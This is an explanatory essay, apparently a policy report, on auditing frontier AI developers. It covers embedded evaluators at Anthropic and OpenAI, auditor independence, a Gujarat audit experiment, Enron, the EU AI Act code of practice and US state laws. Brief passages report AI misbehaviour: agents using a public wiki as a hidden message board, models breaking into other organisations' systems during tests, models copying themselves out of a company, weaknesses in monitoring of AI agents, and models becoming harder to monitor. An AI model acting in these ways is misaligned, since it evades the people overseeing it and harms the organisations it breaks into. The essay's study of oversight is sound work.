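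These arrangements give more evidence to auditors but not to readers. To inform readers, Brundage and colleagues suggest several versions of the audit report. The full text would go to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment.

The company may also refuse to share some information even with the auditor. Brundage and colleagues argue that if the company has no adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. Suppose Heron's developer says its filter stops 90% of dangerous requests but won't show the test logs. The auditor should give the company no credit for the 90% and report the refusal. Otherwise, a company with bad results would benefit from hiding them.

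### When findings go out of date

Even an auditor who saw everything could describe a company only as it was at one moment. On 5 November, METR published its verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but by then Anthropic had newer ones.

A series of small changes can also make an audit's conclusion false, even if nobody hides anything or makes an obvious mistake. Suppose engineers adjust Heron's filter, tools or instructions once a week, and each adjustment has a 2% chance of making the conclusion false. After 26 weeks, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%.

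Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Once or twice a year, auditors might review who can approve a release, but a new training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as filter settings, and alert the auditor if they moved outside the range covered by the audit.

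They also propose live certification, in which an audit's conclusion comes with a list of the conditions it depends on. Heron's certificate might apply only to one set of weights, one version of the filter and three named ways of reaching the model. If the developer gave Heron internet access, the certificate would automatically change to "under review" until an auditor had examined the change.

It is hard to decide which changes matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it affects their opinion, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI models. If correcting a typo in Heron's instructions suspended the certificate, the certificate would be under review most of the time and people would learn to ignore the warning. But the developer could loosen the filter every month and keep its certificate if only a new model counted as a change.

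Some findings go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Users may find new uses for Heron, or attackers may publish a trick that gets past the filter. Software that monitors only the developer's settings would miss both, so the certificate also needs an expiry date.

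## Who pays, appoints and checks the auditor

An auditor with good access and fresh evidence may still soften a finding to keep the work. Independence means auditors can report what they find without losing anything. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can ask who chose the auditors, who pays them, who can end the work, who can block or change the report, and what personal ties the auditors have to the company.

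An auditor can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. Suppose a charity pays the auditor of Heron's developer, so the company doesn't control the auditor's income. But the company chose the auditor from five candidates, can cancel their building pass at a day's notice, and used to employ the lead auditor. Calling this audit independent would be misleading, because only its funding is independent of the company.

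### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The METR team at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company using some of the company's equipment and tools. OpenAI chose its four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for scheming) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally).

Anthropic gives METR fairly generous terms. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six evaluators as they would to colleagues. The company gave up any veto over METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether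 it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic had kept more control over METR's earlier work, including a veto over the October review and the right to redact anything non-public from the November assessment. The evidence missing from that assessment might still have been redacted under the new categories, since a company could interpret "model architecture" broadly. But METR could at least have told readers whether it agreed with each redaction.

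OpenAI's assessors each work on an agreed subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, tests can bring it out, it happens in internal use, and anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

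| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A subject agreed with each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing | Fixed for the pilots, such as six weeks or four months |
| Veto over reports | None | None; assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |
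| Delay | No general right announced | OpenAI can request one |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot "much more restrictive" than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention that promise.

Six weeks on one set of tests may produce a better finding than six weeks spread over a whole company. But a narrow scope is risky when the company helps to choose it. If Heron's developer invited assessors to study only its laboratory questions, they could do excellent work and never learn that contractors' conversations bypassed the filter. Apollo Research reduces this problem by reserving the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least see what it didn't examine.

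Delays can also be reasonable. An assessor who finds a way around Heron's filter shouldn't publish the method before engineers have fixed the filter. But if the company asks for a 90-day delay and launches Heron's successor on day 60, customers will start using the new model without knowing about the finding. The assessor could avoid this by announcing at once that a serious finding exists and publishing the details later.

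### Where the money comes from

METR takes no fees from AI companies. Its *About METR* page lists foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does get a large amount of free use of AI companies' models. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, so it shouldn't need a developer's money soon.

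Apollo Research works more like an ordinary contractor. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules prevent crude bribes, but Apollo still has an incentive to win further contracts from the organisations it evaluates.

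According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donors put no restrictions on the money, and Transluce publishes the percentages, but it still assesses OpenAI while taking donations from employees of OpenAI's main rival.

Goodfire has a similar tie, since Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Anthropic may have since sold its stake. But a Goodfire finding that embarrassed OpenAI could help Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

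Bak-Coleman mainly criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. Its rule on control forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator financially or organisationally. The rule doesn't forbid a competitor from doing so, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's stake. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

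The standard's employment question covers only whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors during the evaluation. One person on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report, which let readers take them into account. It might have been better for that person to step aside, because someone hoping for a job has a reason to be lenient even when the talks are disclosed. Bak-Coleman compares the rule with that of the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

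Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some critics have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Such ties could lead an evaluator to exaggerate a danger. Friendships at a company could lead the same evaluator to play it down, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

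### The case against METR as a check

SE Gyges, the harshest critic of the Anthropic arrangement, argues that METR is not a meaningful check on the company (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The essay appeared in September, after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators but before Anthropic announced METR's terms.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges thinks METR would have to withdraw under the same rules, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

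The argument about money is less direct. Free tokens are worth millions of dollars, even if METR uses them only for research. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, and it funded the organisation that METR split off from. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes this can't be proved.

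Gyges also doubts that METR is big enough, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and objects that Anthropic can remove the evaluators whenever it likes.

The claims Gyges disputes go somewhat further than any METR has made. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim it provided meaningful oversight. It wanted to develop methods that governments or other auditors could use. Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, still thinks it is too early to speak of auditing, though she considers it a valuable role to aim for. She and Gyges agree that the word overstates what METR does, but they draw very different conclusions.

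METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its policies are. In March it found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and in October, with someone from Redwood Research, it found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's. It published both results. It also said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company denied crossing. An evaluator that cared mainly about its friends would probably have been milder.

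METR accepted the overall risk rating in all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A sceptic could still doubt its independence, because a biased reviewer would be expected to accept the ratings whether or not they were right. The first review in which METR rejects a rating will be better evidence of its independence than another agreement, especially if Anthropic keeps METR as a reviewer afterwards.

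The objection about removal seems the most serious. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it can't do this work without access that only Anthropic can grant. Removing METR would embarrass Anthropic, which couldn't easily find a replacement with the same reputation. That gives METR some protection, but a less famous evaluator would have much less.

### Bank examiners can't be sent home

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest American banks. Both groups work alongside the company's employees, see internal records and can notice problems that someone who visited once a year would miss.

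The law requires bank examinations, so a bank can't refuse examiners its records or end the visit after a bad report. Obstructing a federal examination is a crime, and the agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice or remove its managers. METR has none of these powers over Anthropic. If it concluded that a release was reckless, it could publish its view and hope that customers, investors or politicians would respond.

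METR can publish more freely than bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. But redactions still limit what readers can check. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Replying for the company on 4 December, White refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted the commercial case against publication but said it didn't rule out sharing the report with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

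Such a copy would let someone other than Anthropic and METR judge whether METR had weighed the evidence sensibly. A bank examiner's superiors, who can read the whole file, check the examiner's work in this way.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Legal powers alone don't make auditors honest. The Indian state of Gujarat had strong rules on paper for auditing polluting factories, but its auditors still misreported on a large scale. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different set of incentives there.

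Since 1996, Gujarat had required many factories to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor who sent a false report could lose their certificate. A factory that broke its pollution limits could face a fine or closure.

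But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they randomly put about half of them into a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

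- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

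Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise checks at factories under the old system. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit, where they looked believable and attracted little attention.

Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false pass, which lowered the rate to about 6%. They also reported higher pollution. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

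Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so these had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because repeat checks would do less if factories could still hire lenient auditors, and higher pay alone wouldn't stop side payments. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

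### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would transfer most easily, because it works with any number of auditors. Random assignment is harder because only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Suppose five organisations could audit Heron's developer, but one depends on donations from the developer's staff, a rival partly owns another, and a third is busy elsewhere. Only two would be left to choose from at random.

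Even a draw between two auditors would help, because neither gains much by being lenient if the developer can't choose between them. If only one suitable auditor remains, an outside body could still make the appointment and stop the developer from waiting for a friendlier candidate. That auditor might become careless if it knew it was irreplaceable, so repeat checks are more important when there are few suitable auditors.

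The repeat checks would need some changes, because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether Heron's risk is low, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. If the evaluators were paid for agreeing, they would learn to copy each other. A second team should instead check facts, such as whether the auditor reran a test as described or left an awkward interview out of the report. If the team had a 20% chance of rechecking each fact, an auditor who had misreported five of them would be caught about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

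Gujarat's auditors wanted fees, so the experiment could remove much of the factories' influence by paying auditors from a central pool. METR already works without fees, but it could lose access. To have the same effect in AI, a reform would have to guarantee that an auditor who writes a harsh report can come back the next year.

### Enron and the overseer of auditors

American accounting got an outside overseer after the Enron scandal. Enron, an energy company in Houston, used partnerships to keep debts off its books and went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so it risked losing both if it audited strictly. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm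 of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee a profession that had largely policed itself. The board is a private nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and companies have to fund it. It decides who may audit public companies, inspects audit firms and can fine them. The act also limited the other services that auditors could sell to a client, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the company's board of directors.

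Congress kept the arrangement in which the audited company pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

An AI version could begin with accreditation, where an overseer decides who is competent and independent enough to audit a developer. This would keep out firms that know nothing about AI models. But there are few settled methods to test candidates on, and a demanding exam could lock in today's methods and leave only two or three approved firms. Accreditation alone also may not make audits reliable, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too. It would be much more useful if the overseer also inspected finished audits and read the unredacted evidence behind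 a few findings. Byrne's committee is trying to do something like this without an inspector's staff or expertise.

Cooling-off periods would stop people from auditing a company soon after leaving it, or joining it soon after auditing it. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include them. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a one-year gap before someone on the audit team can take a senior financial post at the client. A similar rule for AI would have dealt with the job talks during METR's November assessment. Rules for people coming from a company have a bigger drawback, because the engineer who built Heron's filter may be the best person to explain where it fails. The heart associations' rule could work here, with the engineer advising the auditors but not voting on the findings.

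A payment pool would probably be affordable. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, the pool would receive $30 million a year, less than half of what donors promised METR in six months. Since donors can supply that much, the main reason for a pool is that donors can lose interest or have ties of their own, whereas developers would have to keep paying a compulsory fee even after a harsh report. The developers shouldn't run the pool, because together they would regain the influence over the auditor that each gave up by paying into it.

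Developers could voluntarily create a pool and an accreditation body, and they could sign contracts that give auditors a fixed term the company can't cut short. But voluntary members can leave, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to leave. By contrast, Arthur Andersen's competitors couldn't keep auditing public companies if they opted out of the new board.

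## What the EU code of practice requires

Unlike a voluntary scheme, the EU's AI Act binds any developer that sells its models in Europe. Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

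A voluntary code, rather than the article, explains in detail how to do this. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues cover systemic risk in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

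*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, although following the code is not "conclusive evidence" that they do.

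A developer that hasn't signed the code has the same legal duties but must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. If Heron's developer didn't sign, it would have to describe its own methods and persuade the Commission that they were good enough. The Commission would probably still use the code as its standard. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, expects companies to sign the code or comply with its chapters another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the safety chapter might also influence what people expect of developers outside Europe.

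### Eight steps and their records

The chapter covers much the same chain of decisions as the one behind Heron's risk level. An auditor or regulator could follow the chain by asking for these records:

| Step | What the developer must do | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describe how it assesses and limits systemic risk | The unredacted framework and the log of changes |
| Risk identification | List the systemic risks and write scenarios for each | The list of candidate risks, with reasons for dropping any |
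| Risk analysis | Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | Test results, methods and random samples of answers |
| Acceptance | Decide whether the risks are acceptable | The criteria, the safety margin and the justification |
| Safeguards | Limit misuse and prevent theft | A description of each safeguard and its limits; the register of places that store the weights |
| Model report | Explain the assessment and the decision to the AI Office | The dated report and every update |
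| Responsibility | Decide who manages, monitors, oversees and checks the risks | The list of roles, their resources and the papers they received |
| Incidents | Track serious incidents and report them | The incident log, with the date staff first knew of the model's involvement |

The developer must approve its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must include a forecast of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have already reached. An auditor could check a year later how accurate that forecast was. The public may see much less, because the developer has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

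Developers must always include four risks on their list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company whose public policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, such as Anthropic, therefore needs one to comply with the EU code. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and their testing must include open-ended work that could reveal unexpected behaviour.

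In the analysis, testers must bring out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could. Team A asked Heron each question once, without tools, so its test would probably not meet this requirement for an attacker who came back every evening for months. The chapter gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1, though those tests may not have been meant to satisfy the code.

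Developers may express the resulting estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". The model report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss grading mistakes. If staff had graded 10% of Heron's answers incorrectly, there would be a 59% chance that five samples included none of the mistakes. The AI Office can ask for more, and 29 samples would reduce that chance to about 5%.

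### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

For each of the four listed risks, a developer must define systemic risk tiers, which are levels based on what a model can do. The developer may also consider what the model tends to do, or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be above any the model has reached, so that the developer always has a next level to watch for. For any other systemic risk, the developer can use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

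The developer then has to explain how it will use the tiers and why that keeps the risk acceptable. It must do this for each risk and for all of them together. Even if Heron passes its biology, cyber and manipulation criteria separately, someone still has to judge whether the total risk is acceptable.

The developer must add a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, for tests that miss some of a model's ability, and for safeguards that attackers get around or that stop working. The developer should also consider how accurate similar past assessments were.

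Suppose Heron's developer sets the threshold for a tier at 60% on the laboratory questions. The margin of error is seven points, and the company's earlier models were about six points better than its tests had suggested. If the developer subtracts both from the threshold, it must treat any model that scores 47% or more as having reached the tier. Heron would then need the tier's safeguards even with Team A's score of 52%.

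The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate". If the developer chose five points, the line would be at 55% and Heron would still be below it on Team A's score. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer calculated the margin and whether it did so before seeing the score. The deadline for approving the framework doesn't guarantee that the margin was set first, because testing could finish two weeks before release. The log of changes would at least show whether the developer had moved a tier late.

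A signatory may proceed with a model's "development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" only if it finds the risks acceptable. This wording also covers internal deployment. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, then reassess the risks before proceeding.

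### From safeguards to incident reports

Safeguards against misuse must keep working when people try to break them. Security measures must protect the model from outside thieves and from insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out of the company. The chapter describes the outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer doesn't need these security measures for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

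The model report contains the developer's reasons for accepting the risks, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and a description of how the developer made the decision. The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, but the developer must still send, without delay, its reasons for proceeding.

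Developers must also keep the report up to date. If Heron's developer planned to give the model new tools that materially changed what it could do, the developer would have to finish a new assessment before customers got the tools. A company normally has to update the report for its most capable models every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

A developer doesn't have to write a model report for a model it keeps inside the company. It still has to run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as when more staff get access. It must do the full assessment only before putting a model on the market or when an existing report needs an update, so the AI Office could know much less about a powerful internal model than about a weaker public one.

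The chapter offers a template for assigning responsibility that companies can follow to meet the requirement. A board committee oversees the risks, and executives such as the head of research manage them. Another executive, who has no responsibility for research or products, monitors that work. A head of internal audit or someone similar tells the board whether it is adequate. At Heron's developer, an auditor could ask whether the monitoring executive knew that the launch manager had waived the filter for contractors.

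The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

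The company must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its models' break-ins, so the five days would have started only then. Companies must look for incidents, but one that looks less carefully gets more time to report them.

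An OpenAI case shows why the date of discovery matters. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed two days later that it had an incident report, but wouldn't say when it had arrived. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said such reports "are not just a tick-box". OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

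### Who checks what

Under the code and the Act, the developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office each do a different kind of checking:

| | Who does it | What they examine | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework assessment | The developer | Its own framework and whether it followed it | A plan to fix problems |
| External model evaluation | Independent evaluators | The model and its safeguards | A change in the developer's decision |
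| Enforcement | The AI Office | Whether the developer complies with the Act | Orders and fines |

The developer must assess its framework at least once every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think something is wrong. The assessment must cover adequacy and adherence, which correspond to an adequacy review and a compliance review. It must also record each breach of the framework and the reason for it. But the developer does the assessment itself, and the chapter doesn't require it to send the assessment to the AI Office.

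External model evaluations are output audits, so the evaluators don't have to read the minutes of the meeting that approved Heron's release. The third draft of the code, from March 2025, asked for broader outside assessments of systemic risk that included model evaluations. The final text kept the evaluations but calls for outside assurance of a company's risk management only "as appropriate". A signatory can therefore truthfully say that outsiders evaluated its model even if none of them examined why the company accepted the risk.

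External evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. After release, the developer must give enough of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The AI Office's powers come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that haven't signed the code. According to Cornelißen, the Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). Before issuing an order, it usually talks to the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

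Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

With these powers, the AI Office could carry out something close to a process audit. Signatories must track the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and give the AI Office that information on request. They don't have to store it in one place, so an official who asked why Heron's testers had stopped early might get a file that staff had put together that week. The official should also ask for the original messages. The chapter doesn't require the AI Office to carry out such audits regularly, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have an independent audit every year.

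### When outsiders don't have to test a model

A developer can skip external evaluation for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

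This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of Heron, because outsiders would learn little by repeating the biology tests on a model that is worse at biology. The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so they would still have to test the smaller model's hacking abilities if those had improved. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, since developers usually release one because it is more capable.

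The choice of reference model could still cause problems. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out can serve as the reference even if no outsider has ever tested it, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model can serve once the developer has fully assessed it and the AI Office has its report. Suppose outsiders test one version of Heron, and the developer then releases five more, each scoring one point higher than the last. If the developer compared each version with the one before, every increase might look negligible, but the fifth release would score five points above the version outsiders tested. An auditor should ask which version outsiders last tested and compare the newest one with it.

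The other exemption applies if the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, perhaps with a wider safety margin, and justify the exemption in its model report. The auditor should read the call and the applications, because the developer could deter evaluators by offering them too little time or access.

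### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers a year later, as scheduled (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The rules become enforceable only in 2027 for models that were already on the market (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, didn't delay any of this. It postponed rules for particular uses of AI, which are separate from the duties for the most capable models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the rules for certain high-risk AI systems move to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products move to August 2028.

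The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected those models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they dealt with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

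By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests for information after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

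Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal problem is that the Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. The code's signatories have promised to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. If those lawyers are right, the AI Office may be unable to enforce some of the code's most important promises.

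### Is the code too weak or too burdensome?

One criticism is that developers set their own acceptance criteria. Heron's developer could decide that one expected attack in 50 years is acceptable, choose tiers to match, and follow them perfectly. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups made a related complaint, that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. The groups argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

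A defender of the code can reply that a law with fixed test scores would soon be out of date, and that developers aren't completely free to choose their own criteria. They must justify them to a regulator that sees the unredacted report and can run its own tests. For example, the AI Office could reject a threshold of 95% on Heron's laboratory questions as too high.

This reply depends on how well the AI Office can check developers' reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If five large developers each released a major model every 110 days, the unit would get about 17 new reports a year, which leaves roughly two staff-years for each. METR spent about half a staff-year on a single question about the pace of research at Anthropic. At that rate, the unit could examine perhaps four questions per report if it had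 no other work. It would have to choose those questions carefully, and the acceptance criteria would be a good place to start.

Other critics think the code is too burdensome. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, saying it went far beyond the Act. Testing for 20 business days takes up about a quarter of the 110 days between major releases.

But the systemic risk duties apply to only a few companies, and the largest already write system cards and risk reports that contain much of the same information. Signatories can reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and small and mid-sized companies can submit less detailed reports. The burden is probably hardest to justify for a developer that is too big to submit the less detailed reports but has far fewer staff than Google.

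## What American law and agreements require

No federal law in the United States governs how developers manage catastrophic risk from frontier models, though a bill is before Congress and six companies have made a pledge at the White House. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois will also require an outside audit.

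| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Framework and audit duties start in January 2028 | Publish a framework and follow it | Yearly, of compliance |
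| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Publish a framework and follow it | Yearly, of compliance; for the largest developers, also of adequacy |
| White House commitment | Voluntary pledge | Set up internal controls | Of the controls, with no date for finishing |

### Publishing a framework and following it

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and duties in all three state laws as nearly identical. It also reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

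The duty to publish covers the framework and a report on each new model, including a summary of the developer's risk assessments. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, it broke only a voluntary commitment. A similar release in California today would probably break the law.

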